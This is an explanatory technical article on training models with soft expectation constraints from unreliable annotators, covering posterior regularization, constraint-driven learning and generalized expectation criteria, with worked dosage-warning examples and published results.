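# Soft constraints from unreliable annotators as a way to shape model behaviour

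## Annotators, averages and constraints: the background

In machine learning, a soft constraint on an average is a statement about how often a model's outputs should have some property, together with an allowance for the statement being somewhat wrong. Two examples are "in apartment ads, the word *bedroom* belongs to the description of size at least nine times in ten" and "most answers about medicines should carry a dosage warning". A developer can train a model on such statements instead of, or alongside, the usual labels on single outputs. The statements come from annotators, which can be any source of judgements about outputs, such as a person, a written rule, a classifier or another AI model. All of these make mistakes, and a training method that treats their judgements as exact will build those mistakes into the model.

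### Knowing a rate without knowing the cases

People often know fairly well how common a label is without knowing which cases it applies to. Mann and McCallum give examples from text processing in *Simple, Robust, Scalable Semi-supervised Learning via Expectation Regularization*. Someone sorting university web pages might guess that roughly 60% of the personal home pages belong to students. In newswire text, perhaps half the capitalized words are names of people, places or organizations. A model can learn a good deal from these estimates, even though they don't determine the label of any particular page or word.

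Such knowledge is used partly because it takes less work to provide than labels for single cases. The *bedroom* example comes from *Learning From Measurements in Exponential Families* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2009), where the task is to mark each word of a Craigslist housing ad with the kind of information it gives (size, address, contact and so on). A person who labels whole ads has to decide about every word, while one statement about *bedroom* covers all the ads. Sometimes labels for single cases are also unavailable, as when a census or a pooled genetic test gives only a total for a group and not a result for each member.

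Written rules have the same character, even when phrased as absolute. In *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007) listed rules for extracting fields from bibliographic citations: four digits starting with 19 or 20 are a date, "pp." marks page numbers, and each field appears at most once. They found that the rules hold for the vast majority of the data but that some correct labellings break them, as a citation of Orwell's *1984* would break the date rule. Rules like these are really statements about how often a pattern holds.

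With medicines, the hard part is judging individual answers. An answer to "how much ibuprofen can I take in a day?" clearly needs a dosage warning and an answer to "who first made aspirin?" clearly doesn't, but two competent pharmacists could disagree about many answers in between. They could still agree that a model warns too rarely if it does so in fewer than half of its answers.

In the opening examples, the *bedroom* figure describes what the correct labels are, while the dosage figure describes how a model ought to behave. These two kinds of rate can differ. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that a language model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should certainly not assert it in half of its answers.

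### Models, features and averages

Given an input x, a language model defines a probability distribution p(y | x) over all possible outputs y. The older labelling models do the same, but their outputs are sequences of labels instead of text. The base model is the model before anyone applies a constraint or a reward to it. Papers on preference optimization call it the reference model.

A constraint feature, φ, gives each output a number. The simplest kind equals 1 if an answer contains a dosage warning and 0 if it doesn't. Counts work too. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, use the number of verbs in a proposed part-of-speech labelling of a sentence. The expectation of a feature is its average under the model, each output counting in proportion to its probability:

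E_p[φ] = Σ p(y) φ(y), summed over all outputs y

The average of a feature that takes only the values 0 and 1 is the probability that the property is present. A language model has too many possible answers to add up, so in practice one estimates this probability by sampling answers and counting how many have the property. With 1,000 independent samples and a true rate of 40%, the estimate will usually be off by a percentage point or two.

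An expectation constraint is a requirement on this average, for example E_q[φ] ≥ 0.8 for some new distribution q. It applies to the distribution as a whole, not to each output. Ganchev and colleagues require at least one verb per sentence in expectation, and they point out that a labelling with no verb can still have some probability. They accept this loss of control because forcing a verb into every labelling would require the model to keep track of the whole sentence at each word, which their simple model cannot do.

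Slack is the amount by which the average may miss its target. A developer can cap it, for example by accepting 75% when the target is 80%, or add a penalty to the training objective for each point of shortfall. Ganchev and colleagues observe that the two methods are equivalent in that, for every cap, some penalty strength leads to the same trained model. The penalty has a practical advantage when there are many constraints, since it may be impossible to meet a set of strict targets together.

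The word "soft" needs some care, because researchers also apply it to rules about single outputs. For Chang and colleagues, a hard constraint removes every output that breaks it. A soft one subtracts a penalty from the output's score:

score(y) − ρ₁d₁(y) − ρ₂d₂(y) − …

Here dᵢ(y) is the number of labels one would have to change to make y obey rule i, and ρᵢ is the penalty for each change. This penalty applies to each output that breaks a rule. Under an expectation constraint with no slack, any number of individual outputs can break the rule as long as the average satisfies the constraint.

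Many different distributions will usually satisfy a given constraint, and some of them are absurd. A model that answers every question with the same sentence, "check the dose on the packet", has a perfect warning rate. So the methods need a measure of how far a new distribution has moved from the old one, and nearly all of them use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

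It is the average, under q, of the logarithm of how much more probable q makes each output than p does. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a model labels *bedroom* as "size" half the time and as "features" the other half, and a candidate replacement splits the labels 0.9 to 0.1. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

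Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511, so the order matters. With the new distribution q first, as here, the divergence is infinite if q gives any probability to an output that has zero probability under p. Keeping the divergence finite therefore means reweighting outputs the base model could already produce.

### The running example

Suppose a base model p includes a dosage warning in 40% of its answers to questions about medicines. A panel of reviewers, none reliable enough to settle individual answers, reports that the rate should be at least 80%. If φ is 1 for an answer that contains a warning and 0 otherwise, then E_p[φ] = 0.4, and the panel is asking for a distribution q with E_q[φ] ≥ 0.8. Posterior regularization finds the distribution closest to p in KL divergence among those that meet this requirement, which is called the projection of p.

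The numbers are invented, but researchers do measure similar quantities. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) examined how often models released from 2022 to 2025 attach a medical disclaimer to their output. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI companies stop issuing medical disclaimers* (2025), Sharma put 500 health questions to 15 models, and the share of outputs with a warning fell from over 26% for the 2022 models to under 1% for the 2025 models. Although a disclaimer that a chatbot is not a doctor differs from a warning about dosage, the study shows that such a rate is easy to observe from outside and can change greatly in three years.

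The panel's figures can contain both random and systematic error. Random error averages out. If each reviewer's figure scatters by about 10 points around the right one, independently of the others, the mean of 25 reviewers scatters by only 2 points and the mean of 100 by 1. But if all the reviewers work in a poisons unit, see overdoses every week and put the figure 15 points too high, that systematic error stays in the mean whether there are 25 reviewers or 10,000. Systematic error is also easy to miss, because reviewers who share a leaning agree with one another and their agreement looks like reliability. Errors can distort φ as well as the target, because a person or classifier has to decide which answers contain a warning and may get it wrong.

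### How preference optimization works

Developers of language models more often ask annotators which of two outputs is better. Training on these judgements is called preference optimization, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as one of several stages that follow a model's initial training. In the standard recipe, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, the base model writes two answers to the same prompt and an annotator picks one. The developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score r, on the assumption that a larger gap in score means a more predictable choice. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1 means that the annotator picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Finally, the developers train the language model to maximize its average reward minus a KL penalty, β · KL(new model ‖ base model).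 The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. Its loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the base model.

Pairwise judgements don't record how often a behaviour should occur. A reviewer who prefers the answer with the warning in each comparison has no way to indicate that including a warning in 80% of answers would be enough.

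### Where the idea comes from

According to *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957 that a calculation from statistical physics could serve as a general principle of inference. The principle is to choose, among all distributions that match the known averages, the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread out. For example, the ads that Chang and colleagues studied have 12 fields. If we know only that *bedroom* belongs to "size" with probability 0.9, the principle gives each of the other 11 fields a probability of about 0.009, because nothing favours one over another. Maximizing entropy is the same as staying as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the uniform distribution. Replacing the uniform distribution with a trained model gives the projection.

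Cosma Shalizi disputes the principle in the notebook entry *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), objecting that neither logic nor probability theory gives any reason to set a model's average equal to an observed one. Doing so seems natural when a distribution has a single sharp peak, but when it has two, the average can fall between them, at a value that almost never occurs. This is a serious objection to reading too much into a rate that describes the world. It has less force against a rate that specifies how a model should behave, because there is no observation to misread. The remaining question is whether people chose that rate well.

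Three papers introduced constraints of this sort into the training of language-processing models in 2007. Chang and colleagues used a weak model together with a list of rules to label raw text, retrained the model on the result, and repeated the cycle. They set the penalties by hand and kept them fixed so that the data could not override the rules. The drawback is that a bad rule keeps its full weight no matter how much text contradicts it.

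Mann and McCallum's expectation regularization adds a term to the training objective that penalizes the KL divergence between the label proportions a person supplies and the proportions the model predicts on unlabelled data. They also tested the method with incorrect proportions. On a task where the most common label covers 84% of the cases, accuracy fell only slightly when they supplied 61% instead. This is encouraging, but the test was gentle. They made the error by blending the true proportions toward equal shares, which kept the labels in the correct order of frequency, and the model also had some correctly labelled examples to learn from.

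Posterior regularization descends directly from the method of Graça, Ganchev and Taskar in *Expectation Maximization and Posterior Constraints*. Expectation maximization alternates between guessing hidden variables and refitting the model to the guesses. They restricted the guesses to distributions that satisfy expectation constraints. In one task, matching the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, they required each source word to have at most one partner on average. The constraint was strictly false for one of their two hand-checked collections, where the true average was nearer 1.2. Accuracy still improved on both collections, because the constraint corrected a much larger fault, the unconstrained model's tendency to match rare words to almost anything.

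Two years later, Liang and colleagues explicitly modelled the annotator's possible error. They treat a stated total or average as a noisy measurement of hidden outputs. Ganchev and colleagues later showed that the other methods follow from this view by successive approximations. Liang and colleagues distinguish real measurements, which come from data, from pseudo-measurements, which a person sets by hand to express prior knowledge. The same mathematics applies to both. The panel's 80% is a pseudo-measurement because no one counted it, and the noise assigned to it is also a guess.

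## Posterior regularization: moving a model toward a set of allowed distributions

In posterior regularization (PR), a developer turns a figure such as the panel's 80% into a set of allowed distributions, then trains the model to fit its data while staying close to that set. Ganchev and colleagues designed the method for models with hidden variables. For instance, a part-of-speech tagger trained on raw text has the words X but not the correct tags Y. Its posterior, p_θ(Y | X), is its distribution over the tags given the words, where θ stands for the model's parameters.

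Such a model can fit its data well and still be useless. Nothing in raw text ties hidden category 7 to verbs, so ordinary training may fit that category to some other common but irrelevant pattern. To prevent this, a linguist could use the fact that nearly every sentence has a verb. That fact is hard to translate into thousands of transition probabilities, but much easier to state as a requirement on the posterior.

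### The allowed set and the objective

The allowed set is

Q = { q : E_q[φ] ≤ b }

where φ is the constraint feature and b the bound on its average. With several constraints, φ and b become lists, and each average has its own bound. Because the inequality reads "at most", a requirement of "at least" needs a minus sign. To ask for 80% warnings, let φ be −1 for an answer with a warning and 0 for an answer without one, and set b = −0.8.

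Slack enlarges the set:

Q = { q : E_q[φ] − b ≤ ξ for some ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε }

Here ξ lists how far each average may miss its bound, and ‖ξ‖ reduces the list to a single number, such as the sum of the misses or the largest of them. Q must contain at least one distribution. It would be empty if a developer asked for warnings in at least 80% of answers and also in at most 70%, with no slack.

Training then maximizes

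J(θ) = L(θ) − min over q in Q of KL(q ‖ p_θ(Y | X))

L(θ) is the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed data) plus a term for any prior preference among parameters. The objective subtracts the KL divergence from the nearest distribution in Q to the model's posterior, which is zero if the posterior lies inside Q. Training balances this penalty against fit to the data, so the final model's posterior may lie somewhat outside Q if the improvement in fit is large enough. A developer can weaken the constraint further by multiplying the KL term by a number between 0 and 1.

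Ganchev and colleagues justify the order of the two distributions in the KL term with an extreme case. Suppose an annotator supplies a complete labelling Y*, so Q contains only the distribution that puts all its probability on Y*. The KL term becomes −ln p_θ(Y* | X), and the objective becomes ln p_θ(X) + ln p_θ(Y* | X), which equals ln p_θ(X, Y*), the objective for ordinary training on labelled data. A full set of labels is therefore the tightest possible constraint, and a statement about an average is a looser constraint of the same kind.

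### The projection

Finding the closest allowed distribution looks hard, since q has a separate probability for every possible output. A Lagrange multiplier makes it manageable. Put a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit by which the average exceeds its bound, and minimize

KL(q ‖ p) + λ(E_q[φ] − b)

Setting the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives ln q(y) = ln p(y) − λφ(y) + constant. Hence

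q(y) = p(y) exp(−λφ(y)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ p(y) exp(−λφ(y))

Z(λ) only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Each output's base probability is otherwise multiplied by a factor that depends only on the output's features. Two answers that both contain a warning therefore keep the ratio of probabilities they had under p, even if one is curt and the other rambling.

It remains to find λ. Substituting this q into the expression above leaves a function of λ alone, known as the dual. With capped slack it is

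maximize −b·λ − ln Z(λ) − ε‖λ‖* over λ ≥ 0

where ‖λ‖* is a measure of size paired with the one chosen for the slack. For a single constraint it is just λ. The saving is enormous. A 20-word sentence with 17 possible tags per word has about 4 × 10²⁴ labellings, while the dual has one unknown per constraint.

Without slack, the slope of the dual is E_q[φ] − b, the amount by which the current q violates the constraint. A program can start at λ = 0, compute the average E_q[φ], and raise λ while the average is above b or lower it if the average falls below b. The dual has a single peak, so these steps can't get stuck at a lower one. If there is only one constraint and the base model already satisfies it, λ stays at zero and the distribution doesn't change.

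In the medicine example, an answer with a warning has φ = −1, so Z(λ) = 0.4e^λ + 0.6. The base odds of a warning are 0.4/0.6, or 2 to 3. The required odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The projection has to multiply the odds by 6, so λ = ln 6, about 1.79. Every answer with a warning becomes twice as probable as before, and every answer without one a third as probable. The distance moved is

KL(q ‖ p) = 0.8 ln 2 + 0.2 ln(1/3) = 0.5545 − 0.2197 = 0.3348

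or about 0.33 nats. The dual gives the same number at its peak, since 0.8 × 1.7918 − ln 3 = 0.3348.

The exponential form also simplifies computation in older labelling models, such as the hidden Markov model, where each tag depends on the previous tag and each word depends on its tag. The number of verbs in a sentence is a sum over its words, so the factor for the whole sentence splits into one factor of e^λ for each verb. The projection is then another hidden Markov model with extra weight on verb tags, so the standard algorithms for computing averages still work. Ganchev and colleagues prove this for any feature that splits into the same pieces as the model. A feature that depends on the whole output, such as whether an answer is polite, does not split this way.

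### Capped slack and charged slack

Suppose the developer allows a margin of 10 percentage points around the panel's figure. The projection stops at the near edge of the margin, 70%, because going further would increase the distance. The odds rise from 2:3 to 7:3, a factor of 3.5, and the KL divergence falls to 0.18 nats.

Alternatively, the developer can charge for the shortfall at a rate σ and let the size of the miss settle itself:

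minimize KL(q ‖ p) + σ‖ξ‖, with E_q[φ] − b ≤ ξ

The dual of this problem contains no penalty for slack. It has a ceiling instead:

maximize −b·λ − ln Z(λ) over λ ≥ 0, with ‖λ‖* ≤ σ

The example shows why. Each extra percentage point of warnings adds more KL divergence than the point before, and the next small increase adds, per unit of rate, an amount equal to the λ reached so far. With σ = 1, raising the rate adds less KL divergence than it removes in penalty until λ reaches 1, so the rate stops rising there. The odds of a warning have then grown by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the warning rate is about 64%. If σ had been 1.79 or more, the rate would have reached 80%, as under a strict constraint.

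Caps and charges are interchangeable for a given target, but they behave differently when the target is badly wrong. The table below adds a second panel that demands warnings in 99% of answers. The calculation for the last column is explained below the table.

| Target and slack | New rate | Odds multiplied by | λ | KL (nats) | Improves on the base model if the right rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
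| 80%, no slack | 80% | 6 | 1.79 | 0.33 | 61% |
| 80%, capped at 10 points | 70% | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.18 | 55% |
| 80%, charged at σ = 1 | 64% | 2.7 | 1 | 0.12 | 52% |
| 99%, no slack | 99% | 148.5 | 5.00 | 0.86 | 82% |
| 99%, capped at 10 points | 89% | 12.1 | 2.50 | 0.53 | 68% |
| 99%, charged at σ = 1 | 64% | 2.7 | 1 | 0.12 | 52% |

A cap on the slack allows for small errors, but an annotator who names an extreme figure still moves the model most of the way there. A penalty on the slack limits the annotator's influence whatever figure they name. With a penalty of σ per unit of slack, one constraint on a yes-or-no feature can multiply the odds by at most e^σ. The same limit applies to good annotators. If 99% really were the right rate, a penalty with σ = 1 would leave the model 35 points short.

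With several annotators, the choice of norm determines how much a shared mistake can affect the model. If the developer penalizes the sum of the shortfalls, each multiplier can be as large as σ, so ten annotators who make the same mistake about the same feature can multiply the odds by as much as e^(10σ). If the developer penalizes only the largest shortfall, the multipliers can sum to at most σ, so the same ten can multiply the odds by at most e^σ. The second penalty seems safer when annotators may have copied from one another. Choosing σ requires separate evidence about how the annotators err.

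The table's last column answers a natural question about a faulty constraint: how wrong can it be before it does harm? Let t be the right distribution, whatever it is, and compare its distance from the base model with its distance from the projection. The difference is

KL(t ‖ p) − KL(t ‖ q) = −λE_t[φ] − ln Z(λ)

For the strict 80% constraint this equals 1.79w − 1.10, where w is the share of answers that ought to carry a warning. It is positive when w exceeds 0.61, so the panel can overstate the right figure by 19 points before the developer would have done better to ignore it. Slack lowers this break-even point. With the 10-point cap, the improvement falls only from 0.33 to 0.31 nats if the right rate is 80%, and the damage falls from 0.20 to 0.07 nats if it is 50%.

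Ganchev and colleagues used penalized slack to teach a tagger that each word takes only a few parts of speech. "Run", for example, can be a noun or a verb but never an adverb. For every pair of word and tag, they penalized the highest probability that the tag reaches at any occurrence of the word, so the first use of a tag adds to the penalty and later uses add nothing. In the dual, the multipliers for one pair, summed over all occurrences, cannot exceed the penalty weight σ. If a tag fits most occurrences of a word, this total is spread across them and their probabilities barely change, whereas a tag that fits only one or two is pushed down much harder. In English, Portuguese and Bulgarian text, the resulting tags carried more information about the correct ones than the tags from two standard methods, and penalty weights of 10, 32 and 100 gave similar results. On a stricter measure, which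 matches each hidden category to a single part of speech, one of the standard methods sometimes did better.

### The training loop

The projection handles a fixed model. To train one, Ganchev and colleagues adapt expectation maximization (EM). Define

F(q, θ) = L(θ) − KL(q ‖ p_θ(Y | X))

Ordinary EM places no restriction on q, so the best choice is always the posterior itself, which makes the KL term zero. In PR, q has to come from Q, and J(θ) is the highest value of F that any such q can reach. Each round has two steps:

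1. Keep θ fixed and set q to the projection of the posterior onto Q.
2. Keep q fixed and choose the θ that maximizes E_q[ln p_θ(X, Y)], treating q as a set of fractional labels.

The refitting step is the same as in ordinary EM, so only the E-step of existing EM code needs to change. Refitting also increases F, because F equals E_q[ln p_θ(X, Y)] plus the entropy of q, and the entropy doesn't depend on θ.

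The proof that the objective never falls takes one line. Let q₁ be the projection under the old parameters θ₀, θ₁ the parameters after refitting, and q₂ the projection under θ₁. Then

J(θ₀) = F(q₁, θ₀) ≤ F(q₁, θ₁) ≤ F(q₂, θ₁) = J(θ₁)

The left-hand inequality holds because refitting picks the best θ for q₁. The right-hand inequality holds because q₂ is the best allowed distribution for θ₁, and q₁ was also allowed. If slack is penalized, the same argument holds with the penalty included in F.

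Even though the objective is guaranteed never to fall, training can still settle on a poor local maximum. And because the objective includes the constraint, a steady rise is not evidence that the constraint was right.

PR also works with models that predict labels directly and have no distribution over the text. For these models, L(θ) depends only on the labelled examples, so unlabelled text affects training only through the constraint. With no labelled examples, the developer depends on the prior to choose among the models inside Q, which are otherwise equally good.

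After training, a developer can use the model as it is or project its output onto Q again for each new input. Projecting again often helps, because a trained model may satisfy a constraint on the training text but violate it on new text. But it isn't always possible. The parsers described next learn from sentence pairs, and a new Bulgarian sentence has no English version from which to build the constraint.

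### Parsers that learn from noisy translations

A dependency parser links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, called its parent. English has large collections of hand-parsed sentences, but most languages have few or none. Ganchev and colleagues used translated text to carry links over from English to other languages, with film subtitles for Bulgarian and European Parliament proceedings for Spanish. If an English word and its parent both have counterparts in the translation, the counterparts are probably linked in the same way.

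The annotator here is a chain of programs, and every part of it makes mistakes. The English parser attaches some words wrongly, the program that matches words across languages mismatches others, and translators rephrase. The constraint therefore requires the new parser to keep, on average, at least 90% of the transferred links in each sentence, so if a sentence has ten, the expected number kept must be at least nine. Nobody has to identify the doubtful links, because the parser can drop whichever fit worst with the patterns in the rest of the text.

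For comparison, they built a baseline that turns the same links into one complete tree per sentence. It adds transferred links in random order wherever a tree remains possible, attaches the leftover words at random, and trains a parser on the result as if it were correct. With 10,000 training sentences, the share of words attached to the right parent was as follows:

| | Bulgarian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
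| Direct (discriminative) parser, baseline | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| Direct parser, PR | 66.9 | 70.6 |
| Generative parser, baseline | 66.5 | 68.2 |
| Generative parser, PR | 67.8 | 69.5 |

The direct parser gained about 3 points in each language, and the generative parser, which also models the sentence's part-of-speech tags, gained 1.3. The transferred links mattered far more than how they were used. Without them, the generative parser reached at most 55.4% in Bulgarian and 41.7% in Spanish, and its results varied widely with the starting point and the sample of sentences.

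The 10% of slack may not explain the whole gain, because the baseline also fills gaps at random, once, whereas PR keeps revising its guesses about unmatched words as the parser improves. Comparing 90% with 100% inside PR would have isolated the effect of the slack, but the published accuracies do not include that comparison.

Ganchev and colleagues chose the 90% threshold without looking at any correct parses. They split the translated text in two, trained parsers with different thresholds on one part, and kept the threshold whose parser reproduced the largest share of transferred links in the other. This is a sensible check against random error, because memorizing accidental mismatches in one part doesn't help a parser on the other, but it doesn't protect against systematic error. If the English parser always attaches a certain kind of phrase wrongly, the mistake appears in both parts, and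 the procedure favours the threshold whose parser reproduces it best.

### A constraint that reaches the parameters

The word-matching program in that pipeline was itself built using PR. The 2010 experiments also show how the constraint used by Graça and colleagues works. It allows each source word at most one partner on average.

Ordinary training matches rare source words with too many target words, four or five each. A common word's translation probabilities are divided among the target words it matches in thousands of sentences. A word such as "schism" appears in very few sentences, so the model can raise the likelihood by giving some of its probability to target words in those sentences that are otherwise hard to explain.

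Ganchev and colleagues trained on 100,000 sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament's English and French records, then measured the entropy of the translation table, which records how probable each translation of each word is. The average was 2.0 to 2.6 bits under ordinary training, depending on the direction of translation, and 0.6 bits in both directions with the constraint. The constraint therefore reduced the typical word's translations from the equivalent of four to six equally likely options to about one and a half.

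No parameter in the model represents the rule "one partner per word". The projection changed the fractional labels, refitting carried the change into the translation table, and after a few rounds the table itself favoured one-to-one matches. A low-entropy table can still be wrong, but precision and recall against hand-made alignments also rose. In further tests on six languages, the constrained models beat a more complex model in 9 of 12 comparisons.

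Applying the one-partner constraint only during prediction, to a model trained without it, gave worse results than applying it only during training.

### When a helpful constraint starts to hurt

The alternative to the constraint was weak in both of these tasks. Ganchev and colleagues tested what happens as correct labels accumulate, using noun-phrase chunking, the task of marking phrases like "the old bridge" in a sentence. They trained one model on the current word and its part of speech, and another on the neighbouring words and their parts of speech. The constraint required the two models to agree on unlabelled sentences, so each model's predictions served as annotations for the other.

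For this constraint, the projection has a closed form in which the agreed probability of each label is proportional to √(p₁p₂). If there are only two labels, and one model gives a label 90% while the other gives it 50%, the agreed probability is 75%. This is closer to the more confident model's probability, whether or not that model is right.

The baseline was a single model with access to both kinds of evidence, trained only on the labelled sentences. Scores are F1, which penalizes both missed and spurious phrases.

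| Labelled sentences | Single model | Two models with agreement constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| 20 | 79.4 | 84.2 |
| 50 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| 100 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| 200 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 500 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| 1,000 | 91.6 | 91.1 |

The constraint raised the score by 5 points with 10 labelled sentences, but the gain had disappeared by 200, and with 500 the constraint lowered the score by 0.7 points. The likely explanation is that agreement is only approximately right. Some phrases need both kinds of evidence at once, so a model with only one kind should sometimes disagree with its partner. This flaw is small compared with the errors the constraint corrects when labels are scarce, but it outweighs that benefit when there are enough labels.

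The weighting probably made matters worse. At every size, the unlabelled text had the same total weight as the labelled text, so the constraint's influence did not shrink as more labels became available. A developer could have reduced that influence by hand, but PR does not do so automatically. This is a weakness when the annotator is unreliable, because the developer sets the slack that limits how far a constraint can move the model, and that limit stays fixed however much the labels come to contradict the constraint.

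### Keeping one labelling instead of a distribution

Constraint-driven learning, the method of Chang and colleagues, has the same loop of guessing and refitting but keeps only the best labelling of each text. Ganchev and colleagues show that it amounts to PR with charged slack and with q confined to distributions that put all their probability on one output. The guessing step becomes

maximize over y: ln p(y | x) − σ‖φ(x, y) − b‖

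A search program needs only to score candidate labellings, so it can apply almost any rule, including rules that can't be scored one word at a time. But it can't represent a rate within a single case. Suppose that for a question about medicines, the most likely answer without a warning is twice as probable as the most likely answer with one. The method will always choose the answer with the warning if the penalty for omitting it is above ln 2 (about 0.69), and never if the penalty is smaller, so no penalty makes it include the warning 80% of the time.

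Training on only one labelling can also teach the model something arbitrary. Chang and colleagues give the example of the sequence 11101000, under the rule that all the 1s must come before all the 0s. Changing one digit can turn it into either 11111000 or 11100000, both of which satisfy the rule, and retraining on only one of them may bias the model. They therefore keep the 50 best labellings and weight them equally. With the rules also applied at test time, this raised accuracy from 76.0% to 77.8% when there were five labelled citations, but made no difference when there were 20.

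Their experiments also compare a strict rule with a soft one. In apartment ads, a new field almost always begins after a punctuation mark or a line break. A model trained on 100 labelled ads scored 76.3% without this rule and 78.7% when the rule was absolute. When each violation instead made a labelling ten times less probable (a penalty of ln 10), the model scored 80.6%, so allowing exceptions raised the score almost as much as adding the strict rule had.

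Samdani, Chang and Roth (2012), in *Unified Expectation Maximization*, placed the two methods on a single scale. They multiply the entropy part of the KL divergence by a number γ, which turns the projection into

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/γ) exp(−λφ(y)/γ)

At γ = 1 this is posterior regularization (PR). Smaller values sharpen the distribution. At γ = 0.5, for example, a labelling that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. Exact constraint-driven learning is at the far end of the scale, and γ = 0 was used as a practical substitute for it.

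They compared the methods on matching words between English and French, with a constraint that the two directions of translation agree. With 10,000 sentence pairs, the error rate was 23.5% for ordinary EM, 14.8% for the stand-in and 10.6% for PR. With 100,000 pairs, the rates were 16.3%, 9.2% and 8.2%. Keeping the whole distribution helped more with the smaller dataset. An intermediate γ, tuned on 50 hand-aligned sentence pairs, lowered the error rates further, to 9.1% and 7.1%.

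PR did less well at finding relations between people, places and organizations, such as who works for whom. Samdani and colleagues started from a classifier trained on a small labelled sample and constrained the expected number of each relation in the whole collection to within 20% of what the sample's rate implied. The tuned method was significantly better than PR at every sample size, and the version that commits to one labelling came close to the tuned method. A tagging experiment without constraints suggests that the starting model is one reason. Keeping full uncertainty was clearly better when the model started uninformed, but a sharper distribution gave better results when the model had already learned from as few as 5 or 10 labelled examples.

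## Generalized expectation criteria: penalizing the model's own averages

Posterior regularization first finds a separate distribution q that respects the constraint, then refits the model to it. Generalized expectation criteria (GE) leave out q. The developer computes the model's own average of the constraint feature over a set of unlabelled inputs and subtracts a charge for missing the target:

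O(θ) = L(θ) − σ D(b, E_θ[φ])

L(θ), the target b and the penalty weight σ have the same meaning as in PR. The distance D is usually the squared difference or the KL divergence from the target proportions to the predicted ones. *Generalized Expectation Criteria* (McCallum, Mann and Druck, 2007) allows any function of the average in place of D. Someone who expects at least 70% of the documents containing "ice" to be about hockey can therefore penalize a shortfall but not an excess.

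The medicine example shows how GE differs from PR. The model warns in 40% of its answers, the panel wants 80%, and suppose the developer sets a penalty of 1 per unit of shortfall. GE penalizes the whole gap, 0.40. PR lets q move to 64%, then adds a penalty of 0.12 for the distance moved to 0.16 for the remaining shortfall, for a total of 0.28. The PR penalty never exceeds the GE penalty, because q can always stay where the model is. Wang and Manning (2013), in *Cross-lingual Pseudo-Projected Expectation Regularization for Weakly Supervised Learning*, describe the two objectives as identical for models that predict labels directly. In this example they agree only once the model meets the target, when both penalties are zero.

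### The covariance gradient

Training by gradient requires knowing how the average responds to each parameter. Most GE work uses log-linear models:

p(y | x) = exp(Σ θ_k f_k(x, y)) / Z(x)

Each model feature f_k has its own weight θ_k. One such feature might equal 1 when a document contains "goal" and the label is hockey. A small increase in θ_k changes the probability of each output at the rate

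∂p(y | x)/∂θ_k = p(y | x) (f_k(x, y) − E[f_k])

so outputs with more of the feature than average gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by φ and adding up over outputs gives

∂E[φ]/∂θ_k = E[φ f_k] − E[φ] E[f_k] = Cov(φ, f_k)

With many inputs, Cov(φ, f_k) is the average of the covariances within each input. For the squared penalty, the push on θ_k is 2σ(b − E[φ]) Cov(φ, f_k). The gap b − E[φ] scales the push on every weight, and the covariance determines each weight's share.

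Suppose an annotator says that 90% of documents containing "puck" are about hockey. There are 100 such documents, 60 of which also contain "goal", and the untrained model gives each of the 100 a 0.5 probability of being about hockey. For either word, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the documents that contain it and zero in the rest, so over the 100 documents it averages 0.25 for "puck" and 0.15 for "goal". The weight on "goal" therefore starts to rise three-fifths as fast as the weight on "puck", although nobody labelled "goal". As a result, the trained model can recognize a hockey document that contains "goal" but not "puck".

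A Gaussian prior encourages this sharing by adding a penalty of θ²/2 for each weight θ. Reaching 90% takes a total weight of ln 9, about 2.2. The penalty is 2.4 if all of that weight is on "puck", but 1.2 if it is split evenly between two words that occur together.

The choice of distance matters when the model starts far from the target. If a single weight controls warnings, the squared penalty (with σ = 1) pushes it by 0.19 when the warning rate is 40%, but by only 0.016 when the rate is 1%, because the covariance is then close to zero. The KL penalty pushes the weight by the gap between the target and the warning rate, which is 0.40 in the first case and 0.79 in the second. Neither penalty has much effect on a model that almost always warns on 40% of questions and almost never on the rest, because the gap is multiplied by the covariance on each question, which is close to zero when the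 model is nearly certain.

### The cost in sequence models

The conditional random field (CRF) is a log-linear model that labels a whole sequence at once and scores each label together with its neighbour. Ordinary training needs the probability of every pair of adjacent labels, which takes time proportional to n|Y|² for n words and |Y| possible labels. The covariance also depends on how each adjacent pair relates to constrained labels elsewhere in the sequence. Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, compute this with one extra pass per possible label, which increases the time to n|Y|³. A constraint on pairs of labels increases it to n|Y|⁴. For housing ads with 11 labels, this means 121, 1,331 and 14,641 steps per word, respectively.

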